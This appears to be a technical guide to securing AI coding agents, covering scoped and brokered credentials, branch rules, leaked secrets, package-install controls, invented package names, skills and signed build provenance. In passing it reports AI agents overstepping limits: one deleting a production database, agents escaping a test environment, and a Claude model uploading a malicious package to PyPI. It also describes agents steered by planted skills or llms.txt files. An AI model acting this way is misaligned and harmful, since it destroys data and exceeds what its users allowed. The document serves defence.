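| The developer's own login | Anything the login allows, in every repository the developer can change | The login token and all the private code it can read | Until it expires or someone revokes it |
| A long-lived token for one repository | Whatever the token's permissions allow in that repository | The token and that repository's code | Until it expires or someone revokes it, often months |
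| A short-lived token for one job | Whatever the job's permissions allow in that repository | The token and that repository's code | Until the job ends, usually minutes or hours |
| A broker outside the sandbox | Whatever the credential behind the broker allows | Any code the agent can read, but not the key | While the sandbox can use the broker |

Giving the agent a token for one repository instead of the developer's login protects everything else the developer works on. This is probably the most useful single change, since most coding tasks involve only one repository. That repository is still exposed, and anyone who steals the token can use it.

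A short lifetime mainly protects against token theft. An attacker who finds the job's token in a log the next day can't use it. But the Railway agent needed only one request, so a one-hour expiry wouldn't have stopped it. Expiry also can't recover code that someone copied during the job.

According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, most actions taken with GitHub's job token don't start further CI jobs, whereas actions taken with a personal token can. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, presents this limit as a way to avoid accidental loops, but it also reduces what one misdirected job can set off.

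The broker can hold any of the other three credentials. A broker with a short-lived token for one repository gives an agent much less access than a broker with the developer's login, even though the agent can't read the credential in either case.

### How a broker adds the credential

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in its own microVM, includes a broker. On the charting task, the setup in Docker's *Manage credentials* would work like this:

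1. On their own machine, outside the sandbox, the developer tells Docker where to get the GitHub credential. Docker's example uses the command `gh auth token`, which prints the token from the developer's existing GitHub login.
2. Docker puts a placeholder in the sandbox instead of the token.
3. The agent finishes the chart page and runs a command to open a pull request. The request goes to a proxy on the developer's machine.
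4. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination and that the destination is on the list for this credential. The GitHub list has six domains, including github.com and api.github.com.
5. If the request uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, the proxy writes the real token into the header that identifies the sender. It forwards ordinary HTTP requests without adding the token.
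6. GitHub opens the pull request, and the proxy passes the response back to the sandbox.

The agent never has the token, so it can't paste it into a file, print it in a log or send it to an attacker. A malicious package running in the same sandbox can't read it either. By default, the proxy keeps a copy of the token for 55 minutes before running the command again, but the token itself may keep working for years.

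The service that receives the request could still reveal the key, for example by repeating the request in an error message. For custom secrets, which developers set up for services Docker doesn't already support, the proxy masks the key if it detects it in a response. Docker warns that this "cannot guarantee" secrecy, because a service might return the key in a form the proxy doesn't recognize.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a similar broker made by the researchers' employer, Corvic. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without having the key. The researchers also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none received the key. All 16 checks had the expected result. The test was small, was run by the vendor, and didn't include redirects or a compromised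 destination, but it suggests that the basic mechanism works.

### What the broker leaves open

When the broker holds the developer's token, the agent can open pull requests, create issues and use GitHub's API "the same way it would from your host", according to Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools*. While the sandbox runs, a misdirected agent can therefore do anything on GitHub that the token permits.

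Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats out of 25, multiplying likelihood by impact, before and after adding their broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges fell only from 20 to 15, because "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". The scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, but their reasoning is hard to dispute.

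The same problem affects SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and sign commits. By default, Docker can connect the sandbox to the program on the developer's machine that holds these keys. The keys stay outside the sandbox, but according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, any process inside it can use that program to authenticate or sign data. A malicious package could therefore use the developer's key without copying it. Developers who don't need SSH inside the sandbox can turn the connection off.

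A broker also protects only the secrets that the developer gives it. Many projects keep passwords in a `.env` file, which developers usually tell Git to ignore. If the sandbox includes the project folder, the agent can read that file, even in the Docker mode that prevents the agent from changing the original project.

The simplest improvement is to give the broker a narrower credential. For the charting task, the developer could register a fine-grained token for one repository instead of the token that `gh auth token` prints. The agent then can't read the key, and GitHub refuses any request outside the token's permissions.

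Two proposals would restrict agents further. *SUDP* (2026) would have users authorize one operation at a time, so the agent never gets reusable access. Ganesan's design gives each agent a separate key for each service, held in secure hardware, and a person signs a statement of what the agent may do with that key. High-risk actions need new approval, which the person can give on their phone. Ganesan hasn't fully implemented the design. Both designs would have to request approval rarely to avoid approval fatigue.

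### Separate identities and branch rules

When an agent uses a developer's login, GitHub can't distinguish its actions from the developer's. The agent could approve a colleague's pull request in the developer's name. If the agent has its own identity, the team can give it separate permissions and revoke them without locking the developer out.

GitHub limits each Copilot cloud agent task to one repository, one branch, one pull request and 59 minutes, according to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. By default, the agent can read issues and past pull requests only from the repository where it is working, though an administrator can configure broader access.

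According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent responds only to users with write permission and creates its own branches, whose names begin with `copilot/`. It can't push directly to the main branch. Since March 2026, it can also change an existing pull request when someone mentions it there, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). Previously, it opened a new pull request on top of the existing one.

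Branch protection controls whether the agent's work reaches the main branch. If a team requires one approval and a developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval, so another reviewer has to approve the pull request. Otherwise, the developer could approve the change alone, and the agent's separate identity would make it look as though two parties had been involved.

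The rule protects the main branch only if the team has turned on required approvals, and its effectiveness depends on how carefully the second reviewer reads the change. It doesn't protect anything outside the repository. The Railway agent deleted a database without changing any code, so no branch rule would have applied.

Code can do harm before anyone merges it, because CI may run it with access to the team's secrets. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor and holds its CI jobs until a person approves them. This delays test results, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to skip the approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). A team that skips it should first check which secrets those jobs can use.

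Some repository rules, such as one that accepts commits only from certain authors, are incompatible with Copilot and block it completely, but GitHub lets administrators exempt Copilot from them. Copilot's cloud agent ignores content exclusions, the settings that hide chosen files from other Copilot features, so it can read and change those files.

### How often secrets leak

Ordinary secrets leak often and keep working for a long time, which strengthens the case for short-lived and brokered credentials. GitGuardian, which sells tools that find leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that public GitHub commits in 2025 contained 28.65 million new secrets, up 34% from the year before.

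Secrets leaked in 3.2% of the commits that named Claude Code as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, roughly the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of a new Claude model in September, but changes in who was using Claude Code or how they worked could also explain it.

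GitGuardian's annual and monthly figures are inconsistent if they measure the same thing, because a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the peak month's 3.1%. GitGuardian counted about 7.8 million Claude Code commits for the year, 2.16 million of them in December. Even if every month except December had matched August's peak, the average would have been about 2.6%. GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy, so "about twice the baseline" is a safer description of the annual result than the exact percentages, though the rate no longer fit that description by the end of the year.

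The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. GitGuardian identified these commits by the line that credits Claude as co-author, which developers can remove, so any unlabelled commits would count towards the baseline. People who used Claude Code in 2025 may have had less experience or built more applications that needed API keys. From April onwards, their commits were also about twice as long on average, though this difference had disappeared by the end of the year. Longer commits are more likely to contain a secret, so the difference in leaks per line of code may have been small. GitGuardian warns against treating the higher leak rate as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

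Configuration files for agents' tools are another source of leaks. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked at the time. Developers can leak a key by following some official setup guides, which have them put it directly in the file. Ganesan cites a separate analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access without sharing their password.

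Leaked secrets often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Many teams put off replacing a key because doing so can break every program that uses it. If the secrets from 2022 had expired automatically after a year, none would still have worked. This is a much better argument for expiry dates than the comparison between Claude Code and other commits, because it applies no matter who leaked the secret.

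GitGuardian also analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, a 2025 attack that used malicious npm packages to collect secrets from infected machines. On 6,943 machines, it found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files and tool caches. Hiding one well-known file from an agent may therefore leave several other copies of the secrets in it readable. A broker avoids this problem only if the developer leaves no copies of the key readable from inside the sandbox.

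### Is there a measured reduction in harm?

No public study measures how much scoped or brokered credentials reduce the harm done by coding agents. The nearest evidence is a survey by Teleport, a company that sells access controls. According to InfoQ, Teleport interviewed 205 security and platform leaders in December 2025. Teleport reports an incident rate of 76% among organizations that gave AI systems broad permissions, compared with 17% among those that allowed only the access needed.

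Teleport's survey can't establish its conclusion that limiting access can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times. Companies that limit access carefully probably take other precautions too, and a company that has just had an incident may be more likely to describe its permissions as too broad. Companies reported their own incidents, and the survey covered AI in production systems generally rather than coding agents.

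The 17% incident rate may also be based on few organizations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, 70% of respondents said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. If these were the organizations with the 76% incident rate, about ten of the roughly 60 others reported an incident. The difference would still be too large to be explained by chance, but its exact size would be uncertain.

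Laboratory tests have shown only that the mechanisms can work. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker that issued short-lived tokens with reduced permissions blocked four attacks that succeeded without it, including token theft and an attempt to gain higher privileges. The researchers built both the broker and the test environment. Kenney and colleagues have not yet run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a system with a broker, which they say would be the most valuable next step.

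Some of the benefit of limiting a token is clear without a field study. If GitHub enforces the limits correctly, a token for the charting repository can't change another project, whatever the agent has read or decided. The amount of harm agents do within the access they need for their work is still unknown. To limit that harm, the ability to undo an action may matter more than the credential. Railway now applies its 48-hour window to deletions made through the API, even when the token allows them. An agent with legitimate access to a production database can still make the same mistake, but the customer has two days to reverse it.

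## Which packages should an agent be allowed to install?

Developers can usually let an agent install the exact package versions that a project already uses. A person should approve any package that is new to the project, and the agent should not be able to install a new version of any package until a few days after its release. The evidence is strongest for the waiting period. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from past attacks and found that a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40.

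### What happens during an install

A package manager is the program that fetches packages from a registry. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, pnpm or Yarn, and Python developers use pip or uv. When the agent asks for the charting library, the package manager goes through roughly these steps:

1. It looks up the name in the registry. Whoever registered that name controls what comes back.
2. It chooses a version, normally the newest one that fits the project's requirements.
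3. It reads the list of packages that the library itself needs, and repeats the first two steps for each of them, then for their dependencies, and so on.
4. It downloads everything and records the exact versions in the lockfile.
5. It may then run scripts that came with the packages, using the agent's access rights.

An agent usually chooses only the top-level package, not the indirect dependencies installed with it. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), a modern JavaScript application has hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies, and developers never look at most of them.

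Projects also rarely require one exact version. The requirement `3.2.2` accepts only that version, but `~2.2.0` accepts later small fixes to 2.2, and `^1.0.0` accepts any later release before version 2. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites work by Decan and Mens, who found that most requirements are ranges that accept new releases automatically. A malicious release can therefore get into a project without anyone choosing it. In a February 2026 report, Datadog, which sells monitoring and security tools, found that half the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

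### Names that models make up

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. This is usually harmless because the install fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can register names that models tend to invent and wait for an agent to install them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

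In an early demonstration, Lanyado noticed that models kept suggesting a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli, and published a harmless package under that name (*Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*). It had 30,000 downloads in three months. The number of developers who downloaded it was probably much smaller, because mirrors and automated scanners also download packages.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) described the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist. Sixteen models, mostly from 2024 or earlier, wrote 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

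Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented package names at rates from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini), about the level of the commercial models two years earlier. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the test, had a rate of 4.8%, higher than both Claude models but far below the 21.7% average for open-source models in the earlier study. All five invented names more often in Python (4.4–6.0%) than in JavaScript (1.7–2.9%). The prompts had been public since January 2025, so some models may have trained on them, which would lower their measured rates. Newer models have come out since.

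All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models at once, though four of the names are in an organization's reserved space on npm, so outsiders can't register them.

Attackers don't seem to have registered many invented names yet. Of the 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 within about six months. Only one of those is known to have contained malware, but Churilov didn't inspect most of the others. If registered names come up as often as other invented ones, about one in 2,000 package mentions would point to a name that someone had since registered, maliciously or not. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

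These rates are for models answering a single question, whereas a coding agent can check its work. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), agents that run the install and read the errors end up with about half as many invented dependencies. The post is a secondary source, but the improvement is plausible. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes an advanced agent that made up a package, after which the build failed. Such a failure is a useful warning, but once an attacker registers the name, the install succeeds and the warning disappears.

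Looking up the documentation doesn't always help either. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (August 2026) describes a study of 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. The researchers looked at llms.txt files, which companies publish to help AI agents read their sites. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, a file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody owned. Possible causes include typing errors, abandoned packages and model-written documentation.

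The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded packages that sent them a signal when installed. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. In these cases the agents had followed a company's own instructions, as a careful developer might, rather than inventing the names themselves.

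### Approved packages and private registries

An approved-package list protects against invented and abandoned package names, since neither will be on it. A permission rule is a poor way to enforce the list because it covers only the package named in the install command, not the forty dependencies that a charting library might bring in.

A private registry is a better place for the list. The team runs its own package server, fills it with approved packages, and blocks the sandbox from connecting to the public registries. The agent then can't install anything else, whatever command it tries. If it requests an invented name that an attacker has registered on npm, it gets an error instead of the attacker's package.

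This works only if the private registry blocks packages that aren't on the list. Many registries are set up to fetch a missing package from the public registry automatically. A registry set up this way keeps copies of what people install but doesn't restrict it. It also needs its own internet connection, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July through such a connection.

In 2021, as Churilov recounts, the security researcher Birsan showed that a package manager could silently install a public package in place of a company's internal package with the same name. Teams can avoid this by configuring the package manager to look for internal names only on the private registry.

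The main drawback of requiring approval for every package is upkeep, because someone has to approve the indirect dependencies too, and nobody is going to read hundreds of packages. A realistic arrangement is for a person to approve each direct dependency and for automated checks to cover the rest. Datadog, for example, offers a free tool that blocks packages already known to be malicious or vulnerable.

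Most coding tasks don't add a direct dependency, so this prompt would be rare enough that people would read it. It would be more useful if it also showed who publishes the package, how old it is and how many people use it. People should hesitate to approve a charting library that is only a few days old and has 12 downloads, even if its name sounds right.

### Lockfiles and fixed versions

npm's lockfile records each package's exact version and normally a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents, so npm can reject an altered download. Listing a package's exact version in the project's own requirements protects much less than a lockfile, because the versions of that package's dependencies can still change.

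The command `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's requirements. `npm install` followed by a package name adds a new package. A team can let the agent run the first without asking and require approval for the second. Most of an agent's installs, such as preparing a fresh copy of the project to run the tests, need only `npm ci`.

But a lockfile also preserves bad choices. If an agent adds a package during the few hours when its newest version is malicious, the lockfile records that version, and teammates and CI jobs will install the same version until the registry removes it. pnpm partly addresses this problem. According to Santos-Grueiro, if a developer has set a minimum release age, recent versions of pnpm recheck the lockfile at each install and stop if it lists a version that is too new.

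Lockfile changes are also hard to review. Adding one library can change hundreds of lines, and a reviewer will probably scroll past them in an agent's pull request. It makes more sense for a program to check the versions and for the reviewer to look at the short list of direct dependencies.

### Install scripts

Some packages have a good reason to run a script during installation, such as compiling C code. Attackers like these scripts because they run immediately, even if the application never uses the package.

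pnpm stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in January 2025, and npm did the same 18 months later with version 12. The change in npm also covers two less obvious routes. One is the automatic compiling of native code. According to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, attackers had used it to run code from packages that listed no install script at all, so scanners looking only for scripts missed them.

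A dependency can also come from a Git repository or a web address instead of the registry. npm 12 refuses these dependencies unless the user allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency's settings could replace the Git program and so run code even for users who had turned scripts off.

According to Socket, npm 12 skips any script that nobody has approved, prints a warning and completes the install. An optional strict setting makes the install fail instead. Developers can list the unapproved scripts and approve the ones they trust, and npm saves the approvals in the project's `package.json`. An agent can edit that file and might approve a script just to remove a warning, so changes to the approvals deserve a closer look than most of the agent's edits.

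Blocking install scripts removes the easiest way for a package to run malicious code, but the package's ordinary code still runs during tests. Python installs carry a similar risk because pip may run a package's own build code when no prebuilt version is available.

### How long should a new version wait?

When a minimum release age blocks the newest version of a package, the developer or agent usually gets the previous version and may not notice a difference.

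On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a library for sending web requests. According to Datadog, axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. One of the malicious versions belonged to an older release series, so projects that hadn't moved to the current series were exposed too. Someone discovered the attack roughly three hours later.

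Suppose the attacker had published the malicious versions of axios at noon and the registry had removed them at three o'clock. An agent that added axios at one o'clock would have installed malware. With a one-day rule, the agent couldn't have installed the new version until noon the next day, after the registry had removed it.

In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, malicious versions of the build tool nx were online for about four hours. Detection can take much longer, and the standard example is event-stream, an npm package that an attacker gained control of in 2018. More than two months passed before anyone noticed the malicious code, which targeted users of one bitcoin wallet and did nothing visible elsewhere.

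| Attack | Time until discovery or removal | One-day rule | Seven-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios (2026) | About 3 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| s1ngularity (2025) | About 4 hours | Stops it | Stops it |
| eslint-config-prettier (2025) and @rspack/core (2024), five releases | Over a day, at most 2.5 days where known | Misses all five | Stops four; the fifth has no known removal time |
| event-stream (2018) | Over two months | Misses it | Misses it |

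The third row comes from Santos-Grueiro and covers 41 malicious releases, which were online for a median of 3.1 hours. Many of them belong to the same attacks, so the count by incident also matters. A one-day rule would have stopped every malicious release in 10 of the 12 incidents. Since none of the releases with a known removal time stayed online longer than 2.5 days, a three-day rule would have kept out the same 40 releases as a seven-day rule.

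The rule is probably less effective than these numbers suggest. Santos-Grueiro collected attacks from public write-ups, so the collection leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. It also covers only attacks with stolen passwords or tokens, where the real owner has a good chance of noticing a release they didn't make. That excludes attacks like the one on event-stream, where the previous maintainer had given the attacker access.

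Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, presented a different analysis in October at an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) event. It combined npm download counts with data from GitHub's security advisory database on how long past malware went undetected. Tassio recommends waiting eight days and expects "little to no negative impact on developers". The recommended wait may be longer because the database includes many kinds of malware besides takeovers of popular packages.

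Having a waiting period matters more than its exact length. A one-day wait would have stopped 36 of the 41 releases, and a three-day wait would have stopped 40. An eight-day wait leaves a margin for problems that take longer to discover, and most projects can use a week-old release of a charting library without trouble.

### What if everyone waits?

One objection is that somebody has to install a new version first. If everyone waited a week, nobody would run into the malware during that week, and the attack would succeed later.

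The usual reply is that scanners can find malware without any victims. Security companies routinely download and analyse new packages. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* gives an accidental example from one of the Anthropic security tests that reached the real internet. A Claude model found instructions to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it created a malicious one and uploaded it to PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and reached 15 systems, including a security company's scanner.

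That shows how quickly a scanner can reach a new package, but the other 14 systems also reached it within the hour. It isn't clear how many past attacks scanners would have caught without reports from people who had already installed the package. Half of organizations install at least one package within a day of its release, so for now a team that waits benefits from those that don't. That benefit could shrink if every team waited.

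Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over, and points out that code which doesn't run during installation already takes longer to discover. But an attacker who waits has to leave the code where scanners can read it, and gives the owner of a stolen account several more days to notice the theft. This makes an attack harder but still possible, as event-stream shows. A longer wait is a poor defense against attacks of that kind. A sandbox and narrow credentials are more promising because they limit what the package can do once it runs.

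The most practical objection to an age rule is that it delays urgent fixes. If a maintainer repairs a serious flaw today, a seven-day rule keeps a project that uses the package vulnerable for another week. When npm introduced its age rule in February 2026, it offered no way to exempt a package. Socket (2026) reported that users objected because they wanted to install urgent fixes and their own company's packages without a delay.

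npm has since added exemptions and a warning for cases where the rule blocks a security fix, according to npm's release notes. pnpm had an exemption list from the start. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies automatically, now waits three days by default but skips the wait for security updates.

Exemptions should be narrow. Santos-Grueiro recommends limiting each one to an exact version, and illustrates why with a related pnpm check on how a release was published. The check blocks axios 0.30.3, which the real maintainers released shortly before the axios attack. A developer who responded by exempting all of axios would also have let in the attacker's 0.30.4. Among public GitHub projects that use the check, 290 exempt whole packages.

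A person should also decide whether to grant the exemption. An agent that can't install a package might describe the newest version as an urgent fix to get it installed, or repeat that claim from a prompt injection. The developer can check the claim in a minute by looking for a published security advisory.

### Current defaults

The major package managers for JavaScript and Python added minimum-age rules for new releases within about six months of each other, according to the timeline in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026). Their defaults differ. pnpm turned on a one-day wait by default in version 11, in April 2026. npm's rule is off by default, as blog.stephane-robert.info noted when version 12 came out. For Yarn, the University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* tells developers to set a three-day wait and turn off install scripts.

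| Package manager | Age rule available since | How long it waits |
|---|---|---|
| npm | February 2026 | No wait until the user sets one |
| pnpm | September 2025 | One day by default, with exceptions |
| Yarn | September 2025 | Three days in the University of Cambridge's guide |
| uv (Python) | December 2025, for a rolling wait | Whatever period the user gives |
| pip (Python) | January 2026 | The user gives a date or, since April 2026, a period |

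pnpm's default has a gap that matters for agents. Santos-Grueiro calls it loose, because pnpm will still install a newer version if no version that fits is old enough. A package that an attacker registered this morning has no older version, so the default would presumably let it in. If the user sets the age explicitly, even to the same one day, recent versions of pnpm enforce it strictly. It's worth adding that line to the settings.

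A strict age rule also offers some protection against invented package names, but only for the first few days after an attacker registers one. Churilov found that most of the invented names that were later registered had been registered for weeks by the end of the study. Requiring approval for new names is a better control against this attack.

These settings are often in a file in the project folder, where the agent can change them. If the agent works unattended, the team should enforce the rule somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the private registry, or at least have CI check that the settings haven't changed.

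### Plugins and skills

Agents have their own dependencies, such as skills and plugins, which developers download from public collections much as they download packages. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing a certain kind of task. A plugin can bundle several skills with other tools.

A skill can also bring in ordinary packages. *AI vs package management*, a presentation from KTH in Stockholm, shows a skill that summarizes activity in a Git repository. The skill's description file includes a request for a GitHub token and a list of two programs to install, one of them from npm. Someone who adds the skill for its instructions may also be agreeing to install software that can access a credential.

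A skill's instructions need the same care as code, because the agent acts on them. A package manager's age rule doesn't cover them, and many skills have no fixed version. The Substack newsletter uniqueviolation describes a setup in which the agent's machine re-downloads a skill's instructions from a single website every five minutes. Whoever controls that website can change what every agent using this setup does, long after users reviewed the original text.

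The remedy is to pin a skill or plugin to one reviewed version and read the changes before updating. The pin is only reliable if the agent checks the downloaded files against a recorded checksum or commit ID and does not load them if they differ. Teams can also keep approved skills in their own repository, where updates arrive as pull requests and a colleague can see which sentences have changed.

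## What does signed build provenance prove?

Signed build provenance shows that a package file came from a particular build of a particular repository, and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is safe to run. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a maker of popular open-source JavaScript libraries, and these versions carried valid provenance.

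Signed build provenance records who built a package and from what, which a lockfile does not. The checksum in a lockfile only lets npm confirm that the package is the same file as last time.

### Hashes and signatures

A lockfile's checksum is a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, the hash of the text `abc` begins with ba7816bf and the hash of `abcd` begins with 88d4266f. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a statement about a hash effectively applies to one exact file.

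A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a statement, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If someone alters the statement afterwards, the check fails. A valid signature shows which key signed the statement, but not whether the statement is true or whether the right person used the key.

### From a commit to an install

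Suppose the maintainers of the charting library fix a bug and release a new version through GitHub and npm. With provenance, the release goes roughly like this:

1. A maintainer merges the fix into the main branch, which starts the release job in CI.
2. GitHub issues the job a short-lived identity token. The token names the repository, the branch and the workflow, which is the file that defines the job.
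3. The job downloads the library's own dependencies, runs the tests and builds the package file.
4. The job writes an attestation that contains the file's hash and signs it through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends Sigstore the public one along with its identity token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow for a few minutes. It also keeps a public log of signatures, so people can still check this one after the certificate expires.
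5. The job sends the package and the attestation to npm, which compares the job's identity with the repository and workflow that the maintainers registered in advance. If they match, npm publishes the package.
6. After a developer or agent installs the library, a verification tool recalculates the file's hash, compares it with the one in the attestation, and checks the signature and the certificate.

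Step 5 is trusted publishing. Datadog Security Labs describes the maintainers' registration as a policy that specifies who may publish a package to npm and from where. The maintainers have no stored publishing token, and they have no permanent signing key to protect because each release uses a new one.

npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025 and creates provenance automatically for packages that use it, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). At launch, GitHub (2025) noted an exception for packages built from private repositories, which got no provenance.

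### What a successful check establishes

A real attestation is a long file meant for programs. Simplified, the one for an invented charting library might contain this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Package | example-charts 3.2.2 |
| Hash of the package file | 4f1c… |
| Source repository | github.com/example/charts |
| Branch and commit | main, 9b27… |
| Workflow | release.yml |
| Builder | Machine hosted by GitHub |
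| Build run | Link to the run on GitHub |

A successful check shows that this exact file came from a specific workflow run, which started from a specific commit. This helps against impostors, because an attacker can publish a package with a similar name but normally can't get an identity token for someone else's repository.

A valid attestation shows that a file came out of a particular workflow run. It doesn't show that the workflow's intended steps produced the file, or that everything in the file derives from the commit. If other code gets into the run and creates a package, that package can also have a valid attestation.

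The check also can't establish that the source was sound. The event-stream attacker had legitimate access to the package, so with today's tools they could have released the malicious version through the project's normal workflow, and every field of the provenance would have been correct. Likewise, if a coding agent accidentally introduces a security hole and a colleague merges it, the attestation accurately records the commit that contains the hole.

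The build's inputs may also be bad, for example if a dependency is malicious. The attestation doesn't show whether the maintainers meant to publish this version.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA, the supply-chain framework mentioned earlier, is the main standard for provenance. It grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance:

| Build level | What it requires | What it helps against |
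|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has provenance that describes how it was built; a signature is optional | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| 2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, which signs the provenance | Impostor packages, and changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps | Interference from other builds, and forgery from inside the build |

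According to SLSA, users at Level 2 have to trust each developer who can influence the project's build, while at Level 3 they trust the platform instead. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2.

A project on GitHub can reach Level 3 if its developers build with a shared workflow instead of writing their own. That reduces the number of people who could interfere with the build, but users now have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

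The build level describes the platform, not the package, so a valid signature alone doesn't show which level a build met. A user also has to know what guarantees the builder named in the attestation provides.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack's *Postmortem* reports that, in the May attack, untrusted code from outside the project had gained influence over its trusted release build. At about 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an ordinary fix, which started that build as usual. npm received the first malicious packages at 19:20. Another merge started a second run, and npm received the rest at 19:26. In total, the attacker published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

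The malicious code published the packages with the release job's own short-lived identity. npm accepted them because they came from the right repository, workflow and branch. The attacker didn't steal a long-lived npm token, because the release process didn't use one.

npm's documentation had described the tokens used in trusted publishing as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused". That was too strong, because code that controls part of the job can use the job's identity while the job is running. The short lifetime didn't help, since this attacker needed the identity for only a few seconds.

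The malware collected credentials from machines that installed the packages and tried to spread by publishing infected versions of other packages the victims maintained. According to SLSA, it reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. It also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, on the day of the attack. The security firm Mandiant later investigated and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to its users.

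TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. TanStack's summary puts the delay at less than 20 minutes, but its timeline lists the researcher's report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious release. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the packages itself because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. Waiting for npm to remove them added hours when people could still install them. Even so, a minimum release age of one day would probably have protected most projects.

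The quick detection was partly luck. The malware broke the project's tests, so both release runs ended in failure, and TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### Did SLSA Level 3 fail?

Several reports said the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If that were right, the attack would have defeated the strongest build level in the standard, and other projects would have little reason to work towards it.

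SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. Level 3 requires the platform to stop one build from influencing another and to keep the build's own steps from accessing the signing identity. The platform that built TanStack's packages did neither. According to SLSA, a platform that met these requirements would have prevented this attack.

The reply is convincing on this point, even though a standards body has an interest in concluding that its standard didn't fail. The attack depended on the kind of interference that Level 3 rules out, and npm's provenance is designed to reach only Level 2. The press reports seem to have confused a valid attestation with a well-isolated build.

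SLSA described the attestations on the malicious packages as "indistinguishable from attestations on legitimate packages". A developer who checked one before installing would have found the real TanStack repository, the real release workflow and a valid signature. Even a stricter policy that accepts only the expected builder would have let the packages through.

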